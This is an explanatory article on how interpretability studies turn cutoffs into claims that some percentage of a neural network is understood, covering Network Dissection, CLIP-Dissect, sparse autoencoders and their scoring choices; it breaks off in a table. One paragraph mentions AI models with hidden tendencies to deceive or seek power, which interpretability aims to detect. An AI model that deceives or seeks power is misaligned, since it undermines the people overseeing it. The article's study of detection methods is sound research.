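# How cutoffs produce claims that a percentage of a neural network is understood

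## How a percentage of "understood" is calculated

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose settings, called parameters, come from an automatic training process rather than from a programmer. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers can read every parameter of a trained model and record every intermediate number it computes, and still not have an explanation. So they break the network into parts, try to say what each part does, and often report their success as a percentage.

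The percentages vary widely. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an AI startup that studies the insides of models, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center answered that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, since the first is a share of neuron poles and the second is a share of everything that goes on inside a model.

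Such figures matter because people read them as progress towards checking a model for hidden problems. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described the long-run aim as a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding faults such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems this way by 2027. An average can stay high while a rare and dangerous behaviour goes unexplained, so "90%" does not mean that the scan is nine tenths finished.

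### Units and activations

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" to mean any part of a network that outputs one number, called its activation, for a given input. The most familiar unit is the neuron. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and most of their layers contain a block of neurons. In the simplest design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and outputs the result. In newer designs, the output can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and Cammarata counts the two signs separately, as two poles of one neuron.

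Many image networks have convolutional channels. Each channel slides one small filter across the picture and outputs a number at each position. These numbers form a grid, with high values wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern. Researchers either reduce the grid to one number per picture or treat every pixel as a separate input.

A person or another AI model describes a unit by looking for what its high-activation inputs have in common. Sometimes they have nothing obvious in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

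### Loss and ablation

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text. The model gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The next-token loss is the average over many tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions.

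Bricken and colleagues use a toy calculation of loss to show how a polysemantic neuron can arise. In their example, there are four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only in context A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and gives equal probability to the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always gives equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss is lower when the neuron responds to two unrelated contexts, so training favours a polysemantic neuron.

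The standard way to find out what a component contributes is to remove it and see what gets worse, which is called ablation. Zero ablation sets the component's activations to zero, and mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes a demonstration in which zeroing twenty units of an image generator removed more than half of the tree pixels from its output. For a language model, the usual measure of damage is the increase in loss.

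That measure is rough. Some of the rise comes from the missing information, and some comes from giving later layers values unlike those in training. The size of this second effect depends on the replacement value the researcher picked. The measure can also understate the damage, as in the cases of "self-repair" described by Quanta Magazine, in which other components take over the function of the one that researchers switched off.

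### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers switched from scoring neurons to scoring features because neurons can be polysemantic. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a fixed combination of neurons. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to copy the activations of one layer of the original network.

The SAE of Bricken and colleagues worked on a layer of 512 neurons. Its encoder takes the layer's activations on one token, written *x*, and computes an activation for each feature *i* in a much longer list:

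fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Training sets the weights wᵢ and the offsets b and cᵢ. The "max" turns every negative result into zero, so a feature can be completely off. The decoder then rebuilds the layer's activations by adding up the directions dᵢ of the features that are on, each in proportion to its activation:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training penalises both the squared difference between *x* and the copy and the total of the feature activations. The second penalty keeps all but a few features off on any one token. Increasing it gives a shorter list of active features but a worse copy. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples, and studied one with 4,096 most closely. One of its features is for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active.

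### Count claims and ratio claims

Percentages of "understood" come in two forms. A count claim gives every unit a score, sets a cutoff and reports

share interpretable = units scoring above the cutoff ÷ units scored

Cammarata's 90% is a count claim based on a judgement about "one main job" rather than a numerical score. Numerical scores make the effect of the cutoff easy to see. Suppose a layer has ten units whose descriptions get these invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.92, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47, 0.41, 0.33, 0.21 and 0.08.

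| Cutoff | Units above it | "Interpretable" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 2 of 10 | 20% |

The network, the descriptions and the scores are the same in every row. Depending on the cutoff, a press release could truthfully say that most of the layer is interpretable or that most of it is not.

A ratio claim has no cutoff. The researcher replaces part of the network with a simplified version, such as an SAE's copy of a layer, and measures how much survives. For loss the formula is

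loss recovered = (loss with the part ablated − loss with the copy) ÷ (loss with the part ablated − loss of the intact model)

A perfect copy scores 100%, and a copy no better than ablation scores zero. Bricken and colleagues' best-known figure, 79% for the SAE with 4,096 features, is calculated this way. Variance explained works the same way on the activations themselves. It is one minus the ratio of the copy's squared error to the variance, so a copy that always gives the average activation scores zero. Other studies take part of a model and report how much of the full model's behaviour on some task it reproduces.

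A reported percentage can lack the zero point needed to interpret it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, zeroed the weakest 92.2% of a certain group of neuron activations in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised the loss 2.9% above the intact model's. Whether that increase is small depends on how much the whole group contributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss rose from 2.00 to 2.058. The remaining activations preserve 71% of the group's contribution if zeroing the whole group would have raised the loss to 2.20, and 97% if it would have raised the loss to 4.00.

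### The choices behind either figure

To calculate such a percentage, researchers have to choose which units to include, which inputs to test them on, what score to use, where to put the cutoff or zero point, and how to average the results. Oikarinen and colleagues, who fitted the methods of 19 studies into one framework, divide the choice of score into three parts: the formula, the source of the labels for what each input contains, and whether those labels apply to whole inputs or to single pixels or tokens.

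The percentage depends on which units are counted in the denominator. Of their 4,096 features, Bricken and colleagues left out 168 that were never active on 100 million examples and 292 that were active less than once in a million. This is reasonable, since there is little to interpret in a feature that is always off. But if 80% of the remaining 3,636 passed some test, that would be 71% of the original 4,096. The original list may also be incomplete. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. By that guess, interpreting every feature found would cover about 3% of the model's concepts.

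The 2.9% experiment has the same problem. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many separate blocks of neurons. A router picks a few blocks for each token, and one shared block runs on every token. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks, or 7.8%, and left the shared block intact. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous forum author inneratom-ai (2026) included the shared block in the count and found that the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together instead of block by block, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. The post also gives a reason to ask how many neurons a percentage represents. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5%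 in the largest, while the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

The score depends on which inputs are tested, because a unit's strongest activations usually fit a description best. In many studies, raters see only the inputs with the highest activations and judge whether a description fits them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) objects that this ignores weaker activations, as well as inputs that fit the description but leave the unit inactive. For example, Arabic makes up 98% of tokens where the Arabic feature's activation is above 5, but 25% of tokens where it is barely active. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled evenly from the whole range when they had a person score features. The score also depends on the comparison inputs. Tigges and colleagues report that a judge model, given a neuron's description, predicts with 95% accuracy whether the neuron will be active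 in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text. Passages that nearly fit the description would presumably be harder to judge.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate scoring with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat. Recall is the share of the pictures activating the neuron that fit a description, and precision is the share of the pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that do both divided by the number that do at least one.

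| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a cutoff of 0.6, "animal" passes on recall alone and "cat" passes on precision alone. Showing raters only the top inputs amounts to measuring recall, so it cannot penalise a description for being too broad. Other scores don't reduce activations to on or off. Correlation, for example, compares the actual activations with the ones a description predicts. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether each of 18 scores dropped when they made a correct set of labels too narrow or too broad. Only five passed, including IoU and correlation.

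Researchers rarely have a theory that tells them where to put a cutoff. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, states that its cutoff of 0.5 for an interpretable feature is a round number fixed in advance, and also gives results at 0.4 and 0.6. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a cutoff as "a claim about where the interesting part of a distribution lies" and reports four measurements that failed because the claim was wrong. One threshold was set halfway up the nominal range of some units, but those units operate in the lowest seventh of that range, so the measurement showed little except that they were quiet. Another measurement discarded the top 1% of each unit's responses, which contains the entire signal for a very selective unit.

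Cammarata's count depends on a less precise cutoff, the point at which two jobs count as one. According to a footnote in the essay, the 90% changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what one views as "one thing", and the number stayed in because early reviewers felt unanchored without it. Considering only strong activations, in small samples, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). More data of the same kind would not settle this dispute, because it is about where the cutoff belongs.

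How to average is the choice that papers are most likely to leave unstated. In the ten-unit example, every unit counted equally. If the two units above 0.8 accounted for 70% of the layer's effect, as measured by ablation, the strictest cutoff would give 20% by count and 70% when weighted by effect. The averaging method also changes ratios such as the share of loss recovered. Suppose that ablating a layer adds 1.0 to the loss on one text and 0.1 on another, and that an SAE's copy adds 0.10 on the first and 0.08 on the second. The copy recovers 90% of the loss on the first text and 20% on the second, which averages to 55%. Adding up the losses across both texts before dividing gives 84%.

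## Network Dissection and the 0.04 overlap cutoff

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented an automatic way to count the interpretable units in an image network. Before that, people judged whether units were interpretable. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study of convolutional neural networks (CNNs) in which raters looked at the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly. If more than 75% of the images showed the same thing, the unit counted as an object detector. This was too slow for networks with thousands of units per layer, so *Network Dissection* replaced the raters with a library of labelled pictures.

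### How the method labels a unit

The library, Broden, combines about 60,000 images from five existing datasets. Most labels for objects, parts and materials mark individual pixels, while labels for scenes and textures cover a whole image. Software gave every pixel one of 11 colour names. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, gives the total as 1,197 concepts, although its category counts add up to 1,376.

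The units are convolutional channels, so each one outputs a grid of numbers for each picture. The program runs all the images through the network and finds, for each unit separately, the activation level that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of positions. It then enlarges each grid to the size of the labelled picture and marks the pixels above that level as the unit's active region. For every concept it adds up pixels across the images and calculates

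IoU = pixels that are both active and labelled ÷ pixels that are active, labelled or both

The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. To score a layer, Bau and colleagues counted its "unique detectors", the number of different concepts with at least one detector. Several airplane detectors in one layer therefore add only one to the score.

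This procedure has two cutoffs, one for when a unit is active and one for how much overlap is enough. Zhou and colleagues give a reason for the activation cutoff. They tried levels from 0.25% to 4% of positions and found that a tighter level misses some objects, while a looser one gives more units general labels such as colours and textures. At the 0.5% level, one unit responds to paintings and another to horses, but at a looser level the best label for both is "brown". So this cutoff can change what a unit is said to detect as well as whether it passes. Neither paper gives a reason for the overlap cutoff of 0.04. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls it "surprisingly low".

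### What an overlap of 0.04 means

Write *a* for the share of pixels where the unit is active, *c* for the share that the concept covers, and *o* for the share where both are true. Then

IoU = o ÷ (a + c − o)

If the two regions are the same size, they reach the 0.04 cutoff when about 7.7% of each region overlaps the other, which sounds low.

But the regions are rarely the same size, because the activation cutoff fixes *a* at about 0.5%. Take a concept that covers 5% of pixels. If the unit has nothing to do with the concept, the expected overlap is 5% of 0.5%, or 0.025% of pixels, and the IoU is about 0.005. If every active pixel falls on the concept, the IoU is 0.5 ÷ 5, or 0.1. No unit can do better than that, however well it matches the concept. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

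| Concept covers | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU | Share of active pixels that must fall on the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of pixels | 0.002 | 1 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.1 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.005 | 0.025 | impossible |

A single cutoff of 0.04 is lenient for small concepts and very strict for large ones. A concept cannot have a detector if it covers more than 12.5% of pixels or less than 0.02%. Colours are close to the upper limit. Each pixel is assigned one of 11 colour names, so the average colour covers 9% of pixels and its highest possible IoU is 0.055.

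A looser activation level raises the limit, which may be one reason colour labels become more common, though probably not the only one. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found that colours and objects have similar average areas in their data, yet a looser level produced more colour labels and fewer object labels.

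The table assumes that a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels counted, which is a simplification. Bau and colleagues counted pixels only in images with at least one label from the concept's category, because the five source datasets labelled different things. A unit can be active on more or less than 0.5% of the pixels in those images. If it were active on 2% of them, a concept covering 5% would have a chance IoU of about 0.014 and a maximum IoU of 0.4.

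These chance figures are for a single concept chosen in advance, but the method picks the best of 1,197. Scores for unrelated concepts vary around the chance value, so the highest of them is well above it. They vary most for rare concepts, and Broden includes concepts with as few as ten images. If each unrelated concept had a 1 in 1,000 probability of passing 0.04 by accident, and the concepts were independent, a meaningless unit would have a 70% probability of passing with at least one of them. The real probability could be much lower, but it would have to be measured to know how many detectors are accidental. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) raises the same concern about small positive IoU scores and proposes a different score with a test of statistical significance. Such a test also needs a correction for the number of concepts tried.

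### The human check and the rotation control

Bau and colleagues compared their labels with human ones on AlexNet, an early image network, which they had trained to recognise 205 kinds of place. They recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each unit, the raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and answered whether a phrase described most of the patches.

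In conv5, the last convolutional layer, raters confirmed an existing human-written description for 194 of the 256 units, or 76%. Bau and colleagues called these units interpretable and tested their method only on them. Raters judged 71% of the method's labels descriptive, compared with 91% of the human labels. The gap was wider in the first layer, where the figures were 37% and 82%. It also varied by type of concept. Zhou and colleagues report that in conv5, raters judged 39% of the method's texture labels descriptive, compared with 96% of the human ones, while the method's scene labels did slightly better than the human ones.

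The 71% is a share of the 194 units that people could describe, and it amounts to about 54% of the whole layer. The check is also little help in judging the 0.04 cutoff, because it gives one figure for all 194 units instead of separate figures for high and low overlaps. With separate figures, Bau and colleagues could have looked for the overlap at which raters start to agree with the labels, as later researchers did with other scores. Like other checks that use only the strongest activations, this one could not penalise labels that were too broad.

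The other experiment tested whether single units are more meaningful than random mixtures of units. Earlier researchers had reported that the two look equally meaningful. At each position, the 256 units of conv5 produce 256 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Bau and colleagues rotated the axes at random, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the original ones. A rotation loses no information, and the next layer can undo it, so the network can still make the same predictions. The number of unique detectors nevertheless fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, and the count fell in both.

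The comparison between the original and rotated layers is the strongest result in the 2017 paper. The test uses the same concepts and the same two cutoffs for both layers, and their units are active on the same share of pixels, so accidental matches should affect both about equally. The difference between their results is therefore good evidence that training lines up some concepts with individual units.

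The same result means that random mixtures produced a fifth as many unique detectors as the real units. Some may be accidents, but others may be real, since a mixture that happens to give a large weight to an airplane unit will still respond to airplanes. The rotated layer is therefore not a pure null baseline, but it does show that a unit can pass 0.04 without functioning as a separate part of the network.

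### Rankings and shares

Bau and colleagues wrote that changing the cutoff changes the number of detectors in every network, but that "relative orderings remain stable". This is a reasonable defence of using the cutoff to compare networks, which was their main use of the counts.

It does not help with an absolute share. La Rosa and colleagues ran Network Dissection on two networks trained to recognise places, using labels from one of Broden's source datasets. The average IoU of the best label was 0.05 in ResNet18, with a standard deviation of 0.03. In a sample of 50 AlexNet units it was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The 0.04 cutoff is close to the middle of both groups, where a small move changes the count most. If the scores followed a bell curve, which is only a rough approximation because IoU cannot be negative, the share of units above each cutoff would be:

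| Cutoff | ResNet18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 84% | 69% |
| 0.04 | 63% | 31% |
| 0.06 | 37% | 7% |
| 0.08 | 16% | 1% |

ResNet18 has the highest share in every row, as the defence implies. But its share ranges from 16% to 84% across cutoffs, and its lead varies too. Its share is about twice AlexNet's at a cutoff of 0.04 and more than twenty times AlexNet's at 0.08.

The ranking of networks can also change with the cutoff when one network has many middling scores and another has a few very high ones. Bau and colleagues published example scores for three networks, giving the two best-matching units for each of five concepts (house, dog, train, plant and airplane). All ten units pass 0.04 in every network. At a cutoff of 0.10, ten units pass in GoogLeNet, eight in ResNet-152 and four in VGG-16. At 0.15, ResNet-152 leads with six, followed by GoogLeNet with three and VGG-16 with one.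 These units were hand-picked, so they don't contradict what Bau and colleagues found for whole layers, but they show that the stability of a ranking needs to be checked each time.

With the cutoff still at 0.04, Zhou and colleagues found the most unique detectors in ResNet, but VGG ranked first when they divided the count by the number of units in the layer. They preferred the plain count as a measure of how many concepts a network covers, and acknowledged that it might favour large networks. Dividing by layer size can penalise wide layers. When they widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, the number of unique detectors rose, but widening it to 2,048 added few. The ratio would fall by more than half over that last step, although the layer still detects about as many concepts.

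Other researchers kept the 0.04 cutoff but sometimes dropped the caution. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) charts the "percentage of unique detectors" in each layer. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applies the cutoff to chest X-rays, where the concepts are diseases, but notes that the cutoff affects the count and that only the comparison between models is of interest. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still does not count a detector as interpretable if its IoU is below 0.04.

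### The 2020 update

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) kept the 0.04 overlap cutoff but changed most of the rest of the method. They counted a unit as active at its top 1% of positions, up from 0.5%. They also replaced the human labels with labels from a segmentation model, a network trained to outline objects in pictures, and increased the number of concepts to 1,825.

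The first change alone altered what the 0.04 cutoff requires. With 1% of pixels active, the largest concept that can have a detector covers 25% of pixels instead of 12.5%. For a concept covering 5% of pixels, a unit now passes when 23% of its active pixels fall on the concept, down from 42%. Having more concepts to choose from also makes an accidental match more likely. Detector counts from 2017 and 2020 are therefore not comparable, even though both use "IoU above 0.04".

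In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 512 units, the new version found matches for 93 concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. That is 5% of the concepts tested, and 18 unique detectors per 100 units. The share of units that are detectors could be much higher than either figure, because many units match the same concept.

Freiesleben objects that even the best example units in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 30%. But the segmentation model, which is built to outline things, averages only 23.4% on objects, so 29% is a good score for a unit that nobody trained to detect trains. But labels from such an inaccurate model also add errors to every unit's score.

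A unit with low overlap can also carry a useful signal. Unit 150 in VGG-16 has an IoU of 9% with airplanes. Bau and colleagues tested it on photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, calling a picture an airplane whenever the unit's peak activation was above a fixed level. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of airplanes it accepted and the share of other pictures it rejected, was 85.6%. Gale and colleagues, however, reported poor hit rates and many false alarms for units that Network Dissection had labelled object detectors.

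Both can be right because only two of the 1,000 classes are airplanes. Suppose that unit 150 correctly classifies 85.6% of airplane pictures and 85.6% of all other pictures, and that every class has one picture. It would then accept about 2 airplanes and 144 other pictures. The unit carries a lot of information about airplanes, but most of the pictures it responds to are of something else. Whether it "detects airplanes" depends on whether "detects" means carrying information about airplanes or responding mostly to them.

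Bau and colleagues also removed units to test whether the network relies on them, which overlap scores can't show. The network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Zeroing the four units that mattered most, which had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced this to 64.0%. Zeroing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy across all 365 scene classes barely changed. Units that were important to many classes also tended to have higher IoU scores. These results support the idea behind Network Dissection but not the specific cutoff, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much accuracy fell when they were removed, regardless of whether they passed 0.04.

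### Explanations for lower activations

A label from Network Dissection describes only the top 0.5% or 1% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues extended the method to the rest with Clustered Compositional Explanations, which sorts each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searches for the best description of each range. A description can combine up to three concepts with "or", "and" and "and not". Longer descriptions can fit a region more closely, which by itself raises the IoU.

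In ResNet18 the average IoU fell steadily from 0.27 for the weakest range of activations to 0.09 for the strongest. The weakest activations scored highest, but their descriptions were mostly lists such as "black or blue or grey", which fit almost every picture. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the program on untrained networks, it gave descriptions of the same kind for every range. On these grounds they classed 93% of the weakest ranges as unspecialised, 37% of the next weakest and almost none of the others. All five averages are more than double the 0.04 cutoff, so the cutoff would not have separated the empty descriptions from the informative ones, as the comparison with untrained networks did. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), which uses labels made by a model, reports the same problem in the weakest ranges, where one method tends to give "building"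 and another "person", and neither label is very informative.

Weaker activations still affect the network's predictions. Masking the top 0.5% changed the prediction 12.9% of the time. Masking any one of the four stronger ranges changed it between 11.6% and 13.8% of the time, and masking the weakest range changed it 9.7% of the time. The ranges contain different numbers of activations, so these rates do not rank their importance, but they do show that a label for the top 0.5% leaves out much of what a unit contributes.

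Fewer units also seem to have a single meaning when the lower ranges are included. Mu and Andreas had earlier looked only at the highest activations and found that 31% of units responded to unrelated concepts. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand across all five ranges and put the figure at about 85%, though they warn that such judgements are subjective.

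## CLIP-Dissect and cutoffs set from human ratings

Network Dissection gave no reason for its overlap cutoff of 0.04. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, instead chose a cutoff so that the neurons above it had a good average rating from people, and concluded that 69.7% of the neurons in one image network and 77.8% in another are interpretable. This is better than just picking a number, but a good average can include many badly described neurons, and the raters saw only the pictures that activated each neuron most.

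### How CLIP-Dissect names a neuron

Network Dissection can only use concepts that someone has labelled in a library of pictures. CLIP-Dissect avoids the labelling by using CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, and its training makes a picture's list similar to the list for text that describes it. Comparing the lists therefore scores how well any word fits any picture.

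Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words as possible descriptions. Their pictures came from Broden, the library behind Network Dissection, and from the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet. For each neuron (their name for a convolutional channel), they averaged the grid of activations into one number per picture and took the 100 pictures with the highest numbers. They then scored every word:

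score = log(fit to this neuron's top pictures) − log(average fit to the top pictures of all neurons in the layer)

The "fit" is the probability, estimated from CLIP's numbers, that the word describes all the top pictures. The subtraction lowers the scores of words that suit almost any neuron. The word with the highest score becomes the neuron's description.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the final layer of a network, where each neuron stands for a known class. CLIP-Dissect matched 95.0% of the neurons to the right name from the 1,000 ImageNet class names. The figure fell to 15.9% when they used cosine similarity, a simpler score that compares a neuron's activations with CLIP's numbers across all the pictures.

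Neurons in earlier layers have no known correct description, so their descriptions have to be judged by score. A score of zero means the word fits this neuron's top pictures no better than it fits those of the average neuron in the layer. A score of 0.16, which became the cutoff, means the estimated fit is about 17% higher than average. It is hard to tell from this alone whether 0.16 is a good score.

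### One cutoff for two networks

Two evaluators rated the descriptions of 500 neurons, 50 from each of five layers in both a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, they looked at the ten pictures that activated it most and judged whether the description matched. "Yes" (it fits most of the pictures) counted as 1, "maybe" (it fits about half, or is too generic) as 0.5, and "no" as 0. The average score was 0.655. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons and opposite answers for 2.4%.

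Oikarinen and Weng then pooled the ratings from both networks and looked for the lowest score above which neurons had an average rating of at least 0.75. This gave a cutoff of 0.16, which they applied to both networks. The average rating was 0.64 in the ResNet-18 and 0.67 in the ResNet-50, and calibrating each network separately could have given two different cutoffs.

There is a bigger mismatch between the rated sample and the full networks. The rated neurons averaged 0.655 overall, with an average of 0.75 for those that passed the cutoff and 0.526 for those that failed. About 58% of them must therefore have passed, well below the 69.7% and 77.8% for the full networks. This is probably because the sample has equal numbers of neurons from each of the five layers, while the last layer has about half of all the neurons. If so, late layers have a higher pass rate.

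Their ratings are too low to justify that. Weighting each layer's average rating by the layer's size gives 0.62 for the ResNet-18 and 0.66 for the ResNet-50. If the neurons that passed averaged 0.75 and the others 0.526, the reported shares would imply averages of 0.68 and 0.70. The "interpretable" neurons in the full networks therefore probably average less than 0.75, although only 50 neurons per layer have ratings and chance could explain part of the gap. The gap may also arise because the score compares each neuron with others in its own layer, so a score of 0.16 may not mean the same thing in every layer.

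### What a group average can hide

Even within the rated sample, an average rating of 0.75 does not mean that each neuron above the cutoff has a good description. Suppose 75 neurons pass, 50 with a rating of 0.9 and 25 with a rating of 0.45. The average is exactly 0.75, but a third of the "interpretable" neurons have descriptions rated below a "maybe". If the best descriptions were rated even higher, the rule would let in more neurons with bad descriptions.

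A stricter rule would require a rating of 0.75 from neurons right at the cutoff, instead of from the whole group above it. The published averages allow a rough estimate of the difference. If ratings rise in a straight line from the lowest-scoring neuron to the highest, which is a simplification, a neuron at the cutoff of 0.16 has an expected rating of only 0.62. On the same assumption, the share of rated neurons that pass would be:

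| Rule | Rated neurons that pass |
|---|---|
| Group average of at least 0.65 | 100% |
| Group average of at least 0.70 | 80% |
| Group average of at least 0.75 (the rule used) | 58% |
| Group average of at least 0.80 | 35% |
| Rating of at least 0.75 at the cutoff itself | 29% |

The top row needs no assumption, because the average for all the rated neurons was already 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng do not explain why they chose 0.75. The choice of cutoff is still arbitrary, but the human ratings put it on a scale that readers can understand, which makes it easier to question.

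The label "uninterpretable" is also too strong for the neurons below the cutoff, whose average rating of 0.526 is slightly better than "maybe". Oikarinen and Weng take the result to mean that 20–30% of neurons have no simple explanation, but a low score can also mean that CLIP-Dissect picked the wrong word, or that no single word in its list was right.

The ratings also need a null baseline, which those behind the 0.16 cutoff lacked. In a later study, Oikarinen and Weng had paid online raters score descriptions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). CLIP-Dissect's descriptions averaged 3.57, and randomly chosen words averaged 2.61. CLIP-Dissect therefore got 64% of the possible points above the bottom of the scale, but 40% of those above the random-word average. The 40% is rough because the baseline used only ten neurons per layer and even perfect descriptions might not average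 5.

### Moving the cutoff in Concept-Monitor

In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) used CLIP-Dissect to follow how neurons change while a network trains. They counted interpretable neurons at several stages, and tested how the counts for one fully trained ResNet-18 depended on the cutoff. Raising the cutoff lowered the counts, but for most values the later layers still had more interpretable neurons than the earlier ones, and more of them responded to objects and scenes instead of textures. When the cutoff was too high, some layers had no interpretable neurons. Khan and colleagues used a different similarity score from the one behind 0.16, so the cutoffs are not comparable, and they advise choosing a new cutoff for each method.

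This is better evidence for the trend across layers than for any percentage, but a trend can hold at every cutoff and still depend on which kind of score is used. When people rated CLIP-Dissect's descriptions in the earlier ResNet-18, which was also trained on places, the average fell from 0.64 in the third of the five layers to 0.41 in the fourth, then rose to 0.70 in the fifth. The online raters' scores also dipped in the fourth layer. The two networks had different training and the descriptions came from different word lists, so these ratings don't directly contradict the trend, but they show why a trend should be checked with a second kind of score as well as a second cutoff.

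Khan and colleagues tested several cutoffs for that network but used a single cutoff for some of their other results, including the effect of training that encourages a wider variety of concepts. With this training, the number of interpretable neurons in the last block of a ResNet-18 rose from about 106 to 148 out of 512. In a ResNet-50, it fell from 544 to 361 out of 2,048. Either change could be larger, smaller or reversed at another cutoff.

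"Percent interpretable" also means little without its definition. About 21% of the neurons in the last block of the normally trained ResNet-18 counted as interpretable, compared with 69.7% for the ResNet-18 in the *CLIP-Dissect* paper. The two measurements covered different layers and used different word lists, scores and cutoffs.

### What the ratings measure

The evaluators saw only the ten pictures that activated each neuron most. For that reason, Oikarinen and colleagues, who include both creators of CLIP-Dissect, classify CLIP-Dissect's ratings as measuring only recall.

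A description that is too broad can therefore get a perfect rating. For the neuron that is active only on pets, "animal" has the same recall as "pet", so no cutoff on recall can separate them.

The *CLIP-Dissect* paper gives evidence that the top pictures are unrepresentative. Oikarinen and Weng took the most interpretable neurons from two layers and sampled pictures from further down the activation range. The descriptions matched pictures from the top 0.1% quite well, but many pictures from the top 1% and top 5% were only slightly related. Descriptions of simple features such as colours matched these lower-activation pictures better.

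### Two tests for an explanation score

Oikarinen and colleagues looked for scores without this weakness by altering correct labels in two ways. The missing-labels test removes each positive label with a probability of one half, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until their number roughly doubles, as if the description were too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

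Consider an ideal neuron that is active on 1 input in 10,000, exactly when its concept is present. The calculation gives:

| Score | Correct labels | Half removed | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
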